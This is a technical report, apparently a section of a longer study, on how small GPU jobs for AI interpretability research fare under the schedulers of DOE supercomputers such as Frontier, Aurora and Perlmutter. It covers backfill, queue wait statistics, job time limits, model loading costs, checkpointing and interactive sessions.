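Jobs A, C and D fill the ten-node gap, and Large still starts at 3 p.m. Job B outranks C and D but starts after both because its requested time is too long. At 2 p.m. the 50-node job ends, and for the next hour there is room for 50 more jobs of one node and one hour each. The gap now has more free nodes but less time left, which suits small, brief jobs especially well.

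Job B could start at noon if Large needed only 90 nodes. Ten nodes would be left over after 3 p.m., and B could keep four of them until the evening. A long job can therefore also be backfilled if it runs on nodes the large job does not need.

The scheduler has to rely on the times users request, because a program's actual run time isn't known in advance. If B's owner asked for six hours only to be safe, and the experiment needed just 50 minutes, a more accurate request would have let B start immediately. But if a request is too short, Slurm kills the job before it finishes. Other users' wrong estimates can also delay Large. If the 40-node job finished at 1 p.m., two hours early, Large could start at 2 p.m. without C, which holds six nodes until 3 p.m. So backfill protects the large job's planned start, but the job can still start later than it would have without backfill.

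The method came from Argonne, where David Lifka described it in 1995 as part of a scheduler for an IBM machine. His version protects the planned start of only the first job in the queue. In 2001, Ahuva Mu'alem and Dror Feitelson compared it with a more cautious version that protects the planned start of every waiting job. NERSC's arrangement on Perlmutter lies between the two.

NERSC runs two scheduling procedures. A quick one considers only a few of the highest-priority jobs. The backfill procedure goes through the whole list but, to finish in reasonable time, considers at most 100 jobs for each combination of user, account and QOS. It plans start times for jobs above a certain priority. A job below that threshold can start only if it fits immediately without changing the plan. In NERSC's example, a 10-node job has to wait an hour for its last five nodes, and the scheduler uses the five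 free nodes for a 1-node job of 15 minutes and a 4-node job of 59 minutes.

The gaps on a leadership machine can be very large. Suppose all 9,408 nodes of Frontier are busy with jobs that will end at times spread evenly over the next 12 hours, and the next job needs the whole machine. Without backfill, the average node would sit idle for six hours before that job could start, for a total of about 56,000 node-hours. Real gaps are smaller because few jobs need every node and OLCF uses backfill. But giving large jobs priority, which pushes small jobs down the list, also creates much of the idle time in which small jobs can run.

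### Whether large jobs shut small ones out

A new one-node job on Frontier starts below every capability job in the queue, and capability jobs that arrive over the next four to eight days can also go ahead of it. If rank alone decided when jobs ran, small jobs would have long waits.

Rank against large jobs matters very little inside a gap, however. A 6,000-node job with eight days' credit cannot use ten free nodes, so a small job competes only with others that would also fit, none of which has any credit for size. Their order depends mostly on time waited, with a two-day advantage for debug jobs. A one-node job with a low rank can therefore start within minutes of submission, while the full-machine job at the head of the queue may wait hours for nodes to empty.

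The 2024 figures also suggest that smaller jobs get to run. Jobs below the 20 per cent line used about 42 per cent of Frontier's node-hours, or roughly 30 million. This evidence is limited, because even a 1,800-node job falls below that line. Most of those node-hours could have gone to jobs with hundreds of nodes, and the total does not show how jobs on one or two nodes fared.

Frontier's nodes were running jobs for 86.7 per cent of their available time in 2024, by Abraham and colleagues' count. This left about 11 million node-hours unused, or an average of about 1,300 idle nodes. With backfill switched on, a node should stay idle only if no eligible job in the queue fits on it, so there must have been many occasions when a short one-node job could have started at once. There could still have been long periods with no free nodes, and some of the idle time probably came in pieces too short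 for even a brief job. Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine, was busy for 94.7 per cent of the time in the same year, according to ALCF. Frontier's very large jobs may account for part of the difference.

Small jobs are most likely to be delayed just after a very large one has started. A 9,000-node job can run for up to 12 hours and leaves only a few hundred nodes for everyone else. Every small job in the queue competes for those nodes, and new submissions join at the back. The shortage could last longer if several large jobs run one after another, as Argonne's Big Run Day encourages. Waits for small jobs are therefore likely to vary from almost nothing to many hours.

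Researchers can improve their chances by asking for few nodes and little time. Frontier already limits jobs on fewer than 92 nodes to two hours in the ordinary queue. A two-hour job on one node will fit into most gaps that open while a large job waits for its nodes, and the one-hour job described in section 1 would fit into even more.

None of this gives users a start time they can rely on. Slurm prints an estimate on request, and AMReX-Astro's *Managing Jobs at OLCF*, a guide by developers of astrophysics software, gives the command for Frontier. But an estimate appears only for jobs that the scheduler has already planned. On Perlmutter, the scheduler does not plan jobs below the priority threshold, so they can start at any moment or wait a long time.

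A job may start earlier or later than estimated. NERSC's scheduler rebuilds its plan in every cycle, and a single new high-priority job can rearrange all of it, which NERSC says makes start times especially hard to predict. A job that ends early can open an unexpected gap, while a newly submitted capability job can claim nodes that looked free for the evening. This uncertainty does little harm to a planned run, such as training an SAE overnight, but a researcher who wants to try an idea at 2 p.m. and choose the next experiment at 3 p.m. cannot count on backfill.

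## How long small jobs wait in practice

There seem to be no published figures for the median or longest waits of 1- to 16-node jobs on Frontier, Aurora, Polaris or Perlmutter. In measurements from other centres, many jobs started within seconds or minutes, while a minority waited for hours. Those centres have different users and rules, so their figures are no substitute for Frontier's.

### What is public for the DOE machines

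| Machine | Period | Jobs | Public information on waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | April 2023 to December 2024 | More than 0.5 million | Plots of individual waits |
| Aurora | 1 January to 16 May 2026 | Not stated | Raw job log |
| Polaris | 2023 | 147,513 | Raw job log and a simulated average |
| Perlmutter | Live page | Varies | Averages by QOS |

The Frontier data come from *An LLM-enabled Workflow for Understanding and Evolving HPC Scheduling Practices* by Borch, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), who collected the machine's Slurm records from its first 21 months of production. They report more than 1.5 million jobs in the abstract but more than 0.5 million in the description of the data. They plot each job's wait, excluding outliers, and colour it by whether the job completed, failed or was cancelled, but they give no median or breakdown by number of nodes.

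Borch and colleagues also showed pairs of these plots to Gemma 3, a Google language model. The model's output described shorter waits in June than in March, with more of the March jobs waiting over 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The researchers do not claim scientific rigour for these readings, so they are weak evidence that some Frontier jobs wait more than a day. The comparison also does not separate small jobs from large ones.

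A survey by OLCF gives an indirect impression of waits on two other Oak Ridge machines. In 2024, 95 per cent of respondents who used Andes, a smaller cluster, were satisfied with how quickly their jobs ran, its highest-rated feature. For Summit the figure was 90 per cent, one of its lowest-rated features. Andes mostly runs short jobs on few nodes, according to Borch and colleagues. But satisfaction depends on what users expect, so it is a poor substitute for measured waits.

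ALCF (2026) has published a log of individual Aurora jobs from the first months of 2026, and it has one for Polaris covering the same period. Anyone could use these logs to calculate waits by job size, but there seems to be no published summary of those waits for Aurora. The results could go out of date quickly, because ALCF has been revising its rules for small jobs. In 2025, it kept two queues open to jobs of 1 to 512 nodes until 30 September while it reconsidered the policy (ALCF, *Minimum Node Size Extended for Aurora Tiny Queues*).

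*CQTwin* (Xu, Kurkure and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2023 log from Polaris and found that 69 per cent of jobs requested eight nodes or fewer. These jobs accounted for under 6 per cent of the requested computing time. Of all jobs, 91 per cent finished within an hour. A typical interpretability job would therefore be ordinary on Polaris, at least in size and length.

Xu and colleagues also ran the log through a simulated scheduler, which gave an average wait of 0.384 hours, or about 23 minutes. The real average may well have been longer, because the simulator could use all 560 nodes and ignored reservations and the rules of individual queues. The production queues accept jobs of at most 496 nodes, according to *MARS* (Kurkure, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The average also covers jobs of every size, not only small ones.

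NERSC's *Heatmap of Queue Wait Times and Number of Jobs* is a live page that gives average waits on Perlmutter, which readers can filter by QOS and date. The averages can help someone decide what to submit today, but they do not show how often long waits occur. NERSC's *NUG Metrics 2022* (2022) reports a 21-day backlog for jobs on Perlmutter's CPU nodes, but this figure is hard to apply now because half of those nodes had not yet arrived at the time and using them was free.

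Older studies of Argonne's machines do not show how long small jobs wait either. Patel, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Job Characteristics on Large-Scale Systems*, analysed long-term logs from Intrepid and Mira, two of Aurora's predecessors. The smallest block a job could occupy on Mira was 512 nodes, so we could learn little from its wait times about jobs that need one node.

### Waits measured at other centres

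The longest record is from Owens, a cluster that the Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) ran from 2016 to 2025. According to OSC's *Owens cluster history by the numbers*, the cluster ran about 36 million jobs, most of them on a single node. Of all jobs, 76.8 per cent waited less than 30 minutes, but the average wait was about 64 minutes. The other 23.2 per cent must therefore have waited between 2.9 and 4.6 hours on average, depending on how long the first group waited.

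The gap between typical and average waits is even wider at a French computing centre for nuclear and particle physics. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) reports that half of its jobs waited less than 17 seconds once they were eligible to run, but the average wait was 44 minutes, about 155 times as long. Jobs waited a long time when the cluster was full, when their users had reached their personal limits, or when they needed something scarce, such as all the processors in one computer.

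Users who submit hundreds of jobs at once have some of the longest waits in such logs. In *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?*, Garénaux and Bodin (2026) studied about 65,000 jobs from a week in October 2025 and 80,000 from a week in March 2026. The jobs ran on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer with several groups of GPU nodes. They defined a burst as a series of jobs of the same size that one user submits to the same group of nodes within five minutes. Fewer than 150 bursts, each of more than 100 jobs, made up 50 to 60 per cent of all jobs.

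Within a large burst, a job's wait depended mostly on its place in the series, because the scheduler ran the user's jobs a few at a time. When Garénaux and Bodin removed the bursts of more than 30 jobs that followed this pattern closely, most of the long waits disappeared. An interpretability researcher who submits 50 probe-training jobs together creates a burst, but one who runs a single experiment and studies the result does not. The longest waits in a raw log therefore probably overstate how long the second researcher would wait.

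Even without the bursts, jobs on Jean Zay often had to wait. The October data give the following shares of jobs that started within 45 seconds:

| GPUs in each node | Jobs counted | Started within 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 V100s | 6,520 | 87% |
| 8 V100s | 379 | 27% |
| 8 A100s | 1,502 | 39% |
| 4 H100s | 2,844 | 37% |

The V100 is the Nvidia GPU generation before the A100. The H100 nodes were more than 90 per cent occupied on average, yet over a third of these jobs started almost immediately, which supports the idea that a busy machine has gaps for small jobs. But a researcher could wait far less or far longer by using a different part of the same supercomputer.

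Most of the evidence suggests that small jobs wait less than large ones. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018), a study of machines funded by the US National Science Foundation, found that the average wait on most machines was much longer when jobs were weighted by the computing time they used. Kurkure and colleagues simulated a year of jobs on Polaris and on Theta, an older Argonne machine, and found that jobs using more nodes waited longer under nearly every scheduling policy they tried.

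There is less published evidence on requested time. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) states only as a general rule that longer requests typically lead to longer waits. Neither pattern is certain to hold on Frontier, which gives its largest jobs a head start in the queue.

### Why the median misleads

Suppose half of a researcher's jobs start within a minute and one in ten waits more than four hours. The median wait is then a minute at most, which makes the machine sound almost as convenient as a private computer. But someone who is exploring may submit six jobs in a day. If the waits are independent, the chance that at least one of the six takes more than four hours is

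1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

or 47 per cent. Over a five-day week with 30 submissions, it rises to about 96 per cent, and the researcher should expect three such waits.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the same calculation can be done with the Owens data, where about 23 per cent of jobs waited at least half an hour. The chance of at least one such wait in six submissions would be 1 − 0.768⁶, or about 79 per cent. A researcher who submits one long job a week would rarely notice these delays.

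Long waits tend to come together, because a machine that is full at 10 a.m. is probably still full at 11. In the extreme case, where all six jobs on a given day have the same luck, only 10 per cent of days would include a wait of more than four hours, but on those days every job would wait that long. The true figure for our imaginary researcher probably lies between this 10 per cent and the 47 per cent for independent waits. The average number of long waits is 0.6 for every six submissions in both cases.

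### What makes waits longer or shorter

Reservations can leave small jobs as short of nodes as a very large run does. ALCF's *Recurring 8200 Node Reservation on Aurora Ends Today* (2025) describes a Friday in October when the centre reserved 8,200 nodes from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. for system debugging and some large runs. The production and debug queues had at most 9,536 nodes in total, which left about 1,300 for all their other jobs. People willing to use an older version of the system software had access to another 1,088 nodes.

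Machines also empty before planned maintenance. In the simulations by Kurkure and colleagues, the scheduler is given the maintenance time 48 hours ahead and from then on starts only jobs certain to finish before it begins. During the last day, a one-hour job can still start until an hour before maintenance, but a 24-hour job cannot. They found that Polaris did not have enough jobs to fill the machine on that day, so it may be a good time to run short experiments. Polaris had 11 full-system outages in 2024, including two unplanned ones. NERSC's *Perlmutter Timeline* lists updates and repairs on 17 June 2026 and rolling reboots on 1 and 10 July.

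Demand may rise near the end of an allocation period, when projects hurry to use their remaining hours. Garénaux and Bodin suggest this as a possible reason Jean Zay was so busy in their October data, but they did not test it. On Frontier, OLCF's decision to suspend some penalties for INCITE projects from October 2024 could have lengthened waits for everyone else in the last months of that year, but no published data show whether it did.

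Jobs tend to start sooner in quiet periods. On Jean Zay's four-GPU V100 nodes, jobs that started within 45 seconds arrived when an average of 61 per cent of capacity was in use, compared with 89 per cent for jobs that waited longer. Weekends were quieter there. The NSF study estimated that many of the machines it covered would need to be only 10 to 20 per cent larger to start 95 per cent of queued jobs immediately, as long as the centres did not allocate the extra capacity.

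Requesting too much time is the cause of delay that users can control most easily. Jobs on Polaris used an average of only 17 per cent of their requested time, and the median at the French physics centre was about 10 per cent. Borch and colleagues found that many Frontier jobs also finished early, particularly those that had started through backfill.

A long request makes a job harder to fit into a gap, and at Argonne it can also lower the job's rank. Kurkure and colleagues give the formula that ALCF used on Polaris and Theta:

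priority = (time waited ÷ time requested)³ × number of nodes

Suppose a one-node job that requests one hour and a 100-node job that requests ten hours have both waited for two hours. The small job has a priority of 2³ × 1 = 8, and the large one has 0.2³ × 100 = 0.8, so the small job ranks higher despite its size. If its owner had requested six hours to be safe, its priority would be about 0.04, below the large job's. ALCF also favours short jobs on Aurora, but does not state in its policy whether it uses this formula.

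### How well start times can be predicted

Slurm's estimates of when jobs will start are often wrong. *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022) compared them with actual start times on two UK supercomputers, the national machine ARCHER2 and the smaller Cirrus, and found them far less accurate than predictions from the paper's model. This is probably because Slurm has to calculate start times as if running jobs will use all the time they requested, and most finish sooner.

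The British model was trained on each machine's own job records, which covered about 315,000 jobs from ARCHER2's standard queue and 582,000 from Cirrus. Its predictions tended to fall within one to ten minutes of the actual start time. A centre with several years of logs, such as OLCF, could presumably train a similar model, but the accuracy achieved on ARCHER2 and Cirrus may not carry over to Frontier, where a single job can take nearly every node.

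Such models are also easy to overrate. Garénaux and Bodin warn that if jobs from one burst appear in both the training and test data, the model may just be recognising near-copies of jobs it has already seen. They also found large differences between the two weeks they studied, so a model trained on a short period may not work well later. In *Towards understanding HPC users and systems* (2018), Rodrigo, Östberg and colleagues studied older machines at NERSC and found that the variety of job shapes in a queue affected how predictable its waits were.

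A small job that relies on backfill can wait longer when a running job ends early. Aalto Scientific Computing's *How busy is the cluster?* explains that a higher-priority job may then be able to start sooner and take the nodes the small job was going to use. The group, which runs a university cluster in Finland, says it has tried and failed to find a good way of telling users how long they will wait.

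Start times are much easier to predict in queues that accept only small, short jobs. ARCHER2 has one with a 20-minute limit, and the British study left it out of most of its analysis for this reason and because jobs there tend to start very quickly. Twenty minutes would be long enough for many of the exploratory runs in section 2 but too short for most large sweeps.

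## Limits on job length, number of jobs and sharing of nodes

A running job keeps its nodes only for the time its user requested, up to a maximum set by each centre. On Frontier, a job on a few nodes can ordinarily run for up to two hours, so someone exploring a model may have to restart several times a day. Aurora allows jobs of up to seven days but limits each user to two such jobs at a time.

### Time limits and job limits

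The main options for small jobs, leaving aside debug queues and notebook services, are:

| | Frontier, ordinary queue | Frontier, "extended" | Aurora, "capacity" | Perlmutter, "regular" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1–91 | 1–64 | 1–16 | No maximum |
| Longest job | 2 hours | 24 hours | 7 days | 48 hours |
| Running at once, per user | No stated limit | 1 | 2 | No limit |
| Waiting, per user | 4 eligible to start, 100 jobs in all | 1 eligible to start, 100 jobs in all | 5 jobs, including running ones | 5,000 jobs submitted |

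The Frontier limits in OLCF's June 2026 guide match those Ezell and Peltz presented in September 2024. OLCF has announced three more Frontier updates since June, but their titles mention only software, so the limits probably still apply.

Frontier's time limit rises with the size of the job, to six hours at 92 nodes and 12 hours at 184. A user who needed one node for six hours could request 92 and leave 91 idle, but the project would be charged 552 node-hours for six node-hours of work. The extended partition (in Slurm, a partition is a group of nodes with its own rules) allows longer jobs for far fewer node-hours. Users can also ask OLCF for an exception to the time limit.

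Jobs in the extended partition probably wait longer, however, because a 24-hour job fits into far fewer backfill gaps than a two-hour one. A researcher who wants the model for only a working day should request eight hours rather than 24.

In Frontier's ordinary queue, only four of a user's waiting jobs can be eligible to start at any time. The others gain no priority until one of the four starts and makes room. If a researcher submits 26 probe-training jobs, one for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, only four will be eligible at first. All 26 could still run at once if enough nodes are free, because the limit applies only to waiting jobs.

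Aurora's main production queue accepts only jobs of at least 256 nodes, so nearly all interpretability work must use the capacity queue. Jobs of 17 to 255 nodes fit neither queue. ALCF accepts them only in a debugging queue with a one-hour limit or, up to 32 nodes, in a visualisation queue available by request. This gap may soon matter for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 needs 14 Aurora nodes if half the memory is kept free for activations and other data, and by the same rule a model with more than about 3.3 trillion parameters would need at least 17.

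The capacity queue also has a limit of 512 nodes across all jobs. This is presumably a total for all users, since one user's two jobs can hold at most 32 nodes. Sixteen people at that maximum would fill the queue and could hold it for a week. Anyone else would then have to wait, even if large jobs had left thousands of other Aurora nodes idle.

Requesting the full seven days also puts a job at a disadvantage in the queue, because ALCF favours short jobs. If Aurora used the formula from Polaris, a one-node job that requested two hours would have 84³ (about 593,000) times the priority of one that requested a week and had waited equally long.

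The two leadership machines therefore restrict small jobs in different ways. Frontier's ordinary route mainly limits how long each job can run but lets a user run many jobs at once, while Aurora mainly limits the number of jobs. One person exploring one model for several days needs only one job, so Aurora's rules suit exploration better, at least on paper. Frontier's rules suit a sweep that can be split into many short jobs. Perlmutter's regular class has neither problem, since it allows 48 hours per job and has room for thousands of jobs, although only two of a user's jobs gain priority at once.

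### Start-up cost

Loading the program takes up part of a job's time before any experiment can run. Python first imports its libraries, which means opening thousands of small files, and shared file systems are often slow at this. OLCF has a guide to packing a Python environment into one file and copying it to the nodes, which should shorten this step. The program then reads the weights from the file system and copies them into GPU memory. OLCF charges the project from the start of the job, so the charge includes this loading time.

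No one seems to have published measurements of how long large models take to load on Frontier, Aurora or Perlmutter, but Frontier's specifications allow an estimate. The last step, copying the model from each node's main memory to its GPUs, is the quickest, because each GPU can receive up to 36 GB per second. Splitting Llama 3.1 405B across the 16 GPUs in two nodes puts about 51 GB on each, which would take under two seconds to copy at that rate.

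Reading the weights is much slower. The table compares a cautious guess of 1 GB per second per node with 5.5 GB per second, OLCF's figure for the peak read speed of a node's internal solid-state drives. It assumes that each node reads only its share of the model.

| Model | Frontier nodes | Weights per node | At 1 GB/s | At 5.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 18 GB | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |
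| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 405 GB | 6.8 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5 | 400 GB | 6.7 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 431 GB | 7.2 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

The three large models take about the same time to load because they fill their nodes to a similar degree. This holds only if the loading code divides the reading among processes. If a single process reads every file in turn at 1 GB per second, Llama 3.1 405B takes 13.5 minutes and Kimi K3 takes 93 minutes, which is most of a two-hour job.

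The drives inside the nodes are less useful than their speed suggests, because users have to copy their data onto them at the start of each job. The drives write at no more than 2 GB per second, so copying 405 GB would take at least 3.4 minutes before the program could read any of it. Reading directly from the shared file system is probably quicker unless the program has to load the same weights again during the job, for example after a crash.

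The weights also have to be on the shared file system already. OLCF limits home directories to only 50 GB and deletes files older than 90 days from its large working area. A group that returns to a model after a few months may have to download it again.

### How many experiments fit into a session

If one job contains a whole session of experiments, the number that fit is

N = (W − s) ÷ c, rounded down

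where W is the wall time, s the start-up cost and c the time per experiment, including the time the researcher spends reading the result and deciding what to do next. With a two-hour job, 15 minutes of start-up and 15 minutes per experiment, N is (120 − 15) ÷ 15, or 7. If the program crashes once and has to reload the model, N drops to 6.

| Wall time | Start-up cost | Time per experiment | Experiments |
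|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 |
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 |
| 2 hours | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 |
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 21 |
| 8 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 31 |

In a two-hour session, the researcher's pace usually matters more than the loading time. Cutting it from 15 minutes to two would not make room for another 15-minute experiment. Four two-hour sessions in a row would allow 28 experiments, only three fewer than one eight-hour session, if each job started as soon as the last one ended. On Frontier, the next job may not start immediately, and the wait for nodes between sessions could easily take longer than the loading.

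Slurm has an option that might close this gap. A user can submit a second job that cannot start until a chosen number of minutes after the first has started. If the delay is 105 minutes, the second job could start loading the model 15 minutes before the first one ends, though the user would be charged for both during the overlap. The second job still has to compete for nodes, so it might start later than planned, and anything that existed only in the first job's memory would still be lost.

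Start-up takes up a much larger share of the charge when a researcher submits every experiment as a separate job. If the model takes 15 minutes to load and the experiment runs for three, loading accounts for 83 per cent of the charge. With Gemma-2-9B and a start-up time of one minute, the share would be 25 per cent. Separate jobs are therefore reasonable for small models but very wasteful for large ones.

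### What a cut-off destroys

When a job reaches its time limit, everything in GPU and main memory is lost. For an exploratory session, this includes the loaded model and the researcher's work in the notebook, such as saved activations, fitted probes and half-finished interventions. Reloading the model only takes time, but the rest is harder to recover because people often run notebook cells out of order and may not remember exactly how they produced a result.

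Researchers can protect themselves by writing important results to disk as they go. Even large sets of activations are manageable, since a node writing 1 GB per second could save the 4 GB from a 1,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B in about four seconds. But saved activations only help with questions about that unmodified run. To change something and see how the model responds, the researcher has to load the model onto the GPUs again.

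Losing a half-trained sparse autoencoder is worse, because it may have taken hours of computation. The standard protection is a checkpoint, a file with everything a program needs to continue from where it stopped. A training checkpoint contains the current weights, the internal state of the algorithm that updates them, and the position in the data.

Checkpoint files are small for autoencoders. An autoencoder with 16,384 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million weights, or 302 MB at four bytes each. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two more numbers per weight, which brings the checkpoint to about 0.9 GB. Saving it every ten minutes would add very little overhead, and a sudden cut-off would then destroy at most ten minutes of training.

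Simulation groups have handled the problem this way for years, and AMReX-Astro's guide shows that doing it reliably takes care. On Summit, the guide's job script requested a warning two minutes before the time limit. When the warning arrived, the script created a file that made the simulation finish its current step, write a checkpoint and stop. The next job started from the newest checkpoint, or from the one before it if the newest was incomplete.

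The developers found that Summit's job manager sent the warning signal to every process in the job, including the simulation. Most signals would have crashed the simulation, so the developers had to choose one that programs ignore by default. On Frontier, Slurm can send the warning to the batch script alone, which is easier to handle, but whoever writes the script still has to include code that responds to it.

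Checkpoints also help when hardware fails. ALCF warns that node failures on Aurora are "a fact of life", and a seven-day job is much more likely to encounter one than a two-hour job. A model spread over 14 nodes stops working if any of them fails, because each holds part of the weights. ALCF describes how users can manually remove failed nodes from an interactive job and relaunch on the rest, but with such a model they would need a spare node and would have to reload everything.

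### Chaining jobs and dividing up sweeps

With checkpoints, a long run can continue through a chain of short jobs, each of which waits for the one before it. AMReX-Astro has a script for Frontier that submits ten linked jobs with one command. If an autoencoder needs 20 hours of training, and start-up and saving take five minutes of each two-hour job, then each job has 115 minutes for training and the run takes 11 jobs. A single job in the extended partition might finish sooner because it waits for nodes only once.

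Whether a chain continues after a job fails depends on the type of link between the jobs. With `afterok`, the next job starts only if the last one finished without an error. The chain stops if Slurm kills a job at the time limit, so the program has to save its work and exit before then. With `afterany`, the next job starts however the last one ended, but a program with a bug may then fail again in every job of the chain. With `afternotok`, the next job starts only if the last one failed. A user could use this to submit a continuation that starts only if the first job runs out of time.

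NERSC offers a large discount for work that can survive interruption. Jobs in its "preempt" class are guaranteed two hours at the normal rate. After that, Slurm may stop them to make way for other jobs, and the rate on GPU nodes falls to a quarter of normal. An uninterrupted ten-hour training run on one GPU node would be charged 2 + (8 × 0.25) = 4 node-hours instead of 10. Slurm can automatically put an interrupted job back in the queue, and a program with good checkpoints would lose little work.

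Sweeps rarely need a chain because their parts do not depend on each other. A job array lets a user submit one script many times with a different number for each copy, which the script might use to choose which layer to work on. Slurm normally counts each copy as a separate job, so Frontier's limit of 100 jobs would allow an array of 26 but not one of 200. If ALCF also counts the copies separately, an array is of little use in Aurora's capacity queue, where a user can have only five jobs.

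The alternative is to put several parts of the sweep into one job and run them side by side on the GPUs of a node. Two of the projects from section 2 show how much time this can save, assuming that Frontier's GPUs were as fast as the A100s they used:

- The three hours of probe training in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* would be too long for a two-hour job on one GPU. Divided evenly among eight, the work would take about 23 minutes.
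- The map of connections in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* took nearly four hours on one GPU. On eight it could finish in little more than half an hour.

Frontier's two-hour limit is not a serious obstacle for most planned runs, because researchers can divide them into job arrays, or save and continue them through chains of jobs, without anyone having to watch. Neither method helps with exploratory sessions.

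### Paying for whole nodes

Frontier's scheduler always assigns whole nodes, each with eight GPUs. A researcher testing an idea on Gemma-2-9B, which fits on one GPU, therefore holds all eight. If the experiment runs for three minutes and the researcher keeps the node while thinking about the result for 12, that one GPU is busy for a fifth of the time, so the project uses only 2.5 per cent of the GPU time charged to its allocation.

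The charge is unlikely to be a problem. A two-hour session on one node uses two node-hours, so the 20,000 node-hours in OLCF's sample report would cover 10,000 sessions. With Kimi K3 on 22 nodes, a session uses 44 node-hours, and the same allocation would still cover 454 of them, or about two every working day for most of a year. The idle GPUs matter more to OLCF and to other users, who could have been using them. Reviewers deciding whether to renew a project's allocation might see the project as a poor use of the machine because of the idle GPUs.

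NERSC's "shared" class on Perlmutter avoids much of the waste. A job there can request one or two of a node's four GPUs, with a matching part of its processors and memory, for up to 48 hours. The charge is

charged hours = hours × (GPUs requested ÷ 4)

A two-hour job on one GPU is charged as half an hour, compared with two hours in the regular class. NERSC gives the example of a ten-hour job on two GPUs, which is charged as five hours. The project is still charged while the researcher thinks, but at a quarter or half of the whole-node rate, and other people can use the remaining GPUs. Two standard GPUs have a total of 80 GB of memory, enough for Qwen3 32B with about 16 GB to spare. A job that needs three GPUs has to take the whole node.

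On Frontier, a user can fill a node by running eight small experiments at once. OLCF describes one task per GPU, with seven processor cores each, as the most common way to use the machine, and several tasks can also share a GPU. This works less well when the tasks are very short. Ezell and Peltz warn that a job with an excessive number of separately launched steps can slow down, because each step briefly locks part of Slurm, and they recommend running the steps with another program, Flux. But a researcher doing exploratory work usually has only one experiment ready to run, so the node's other seven GPUs will often stay idle.

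Assigning whole nodes is probably simplest for a machine whose main users fill thousands of nodes at a time. Users cannot slow each other down by competing for the same node's memory, and Frontier's staff can run health checks on each node between jobs. But Slurm does not require whole-node assignment. Oak Ridge lets selected accounts share nodes on a pair of 800-node supercomputers it runs for US Air Force weather forecasting, where over 95 per cent of roughly 90,000 daily jobs need less than one node.

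OLCF also has instructions for sharing nodes on Lux, a newer Oak Ridge machine for AI work with more than 500 nodes. Each of its GPUs has 288 GB of memory, over half the total for the eight GPUs in a Frontier node, and could hold a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Access may be difficult for a small interpretability group. OLCF says half of Lux's time is for the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme to speed up scientific research, and the other half is for paying partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months. That is about six times the average discretionary award on Frontier in 2024.

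## Interactive sessions, debug queues and Jupyter notebooks

In an interactive session, a researcher can keep a model in memory and try one idea after another, which suits exploratory work much better than a series of batch jobs. Perlmutter is meant to provide up to four nodes for such a session within six minutes, and its notebooks can run for six hours. Frontier's own notebook service gives one node for one hour and works only from inside the laboratory's network. Aurora has no notebook service, although users can set up a notebook by hand.

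### From request to prompt

On Frontier, this command requests one node for two hours in the debug class:

```
salloc -A ABC123 -N 1 -t 2:00:00 -q debug
```

The request joins the queue like any other job. When Slurm allocates a node, a prompt opens on it, and the researcher can start Python, load a model and type commands. Results appear in the terminal instead of going to a file. The session ends when the researcher exits or the time runs out. Aurora's equivalent command is `qsub -I`, and an ALCF example requests one node in the debug queue for 30 minutes.

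Like a notebook, a Python prompt keeps the model in memory, but a notebook also displays plots and makes it easy to edit and rerun earlier code. A Jupyter notebook consists of a page in the researcher's browser and a server program that runs the code. The server has to be on a compute node if the model needs that node's GPUs. Many centres run JupyterHub, a website that submits the job, starts the server and connects the browser to it, though the scheduler still controls when the job starts.

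### Sessions that start with nobody there

A batch job can start at 3 a.m. without harm, but an interactive session that starts then holds its nodes and uses up its time with nobody there to type. A 40-hour working week covers only 24 per cent of the hours in a week, so a session that waits long enough to be equally likely to start at any hour has a 76 per cent chance of starting outside working hours.

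Shorter waits can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a one-hour session starts just as its owner begins a 40-minute meeting, only 20 minutes are left afterward, and a large model could take a third of that to load. Losing a place in the queue is usually worse than the charge, because the next request starts its wait from zero.

To reduce the risk, researchers can have Slurm email them when a job starts, which helps if they are nearby, or request only what is free at that moment. *Interactive Batch Jobs*, an archived Oak Ridge guide for an older machine, recommended a command that listed how many nodes were free and for how long, so that users could choose a session small enough to start at once.

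Centres can also set nodes aside during working hours. OSC's *Queues and Reservations* lists 12 ordinary nodes and four GPU nodes reserved from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays for small interactive and test jobs of up to an hour. The Ohio centre is much smaller than the DOE ones, but this kind of reservation would work on a machine of any size.

The DOE centres' notebook services cancel any request that does not start within a set time, which is five minutes on Frontier and ten on Perlmutter. ALCF's *Jupyter Hub*, an older guide that still covers retired machines, lists a limit of two minutes for Polaris. Because of these limits, sessions rarely start while the researcher is away, but a researcher who asks at a busy time has to try again. Priority on Frontier comes mainly from time waited, so a request that lasts only five minutes cannot move up the queue by waiting. It succeeds only if a node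 is free or about to become free.

It matters much less if a long session starts while the user is away. A 24-hour session in Frontier's extended partition that starts at 3 a.m. still covers all of that day's working hours.

### Frontier

Any Frontier user can use the debug class from anywhere. Sessions can last up to two hours, and OLCF states no maximum number of nodes. A two-day priority boost places debug jobs above ordinary small jobs. But each user can have only one debug job waiting or running at a time, and Slurm rejects a second one on submission. Researchers therefore cannot queue their next debug session while using the current one.

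OLCF also prohibits production work in this class. Finding out why code crashes is clearly debugging, but spending an afternoon exploring how a model stores facts probably isn't. That work belongs in the extended partition or the ordinary queue, which has the same two-hour limit for small jobs but no priority boost.

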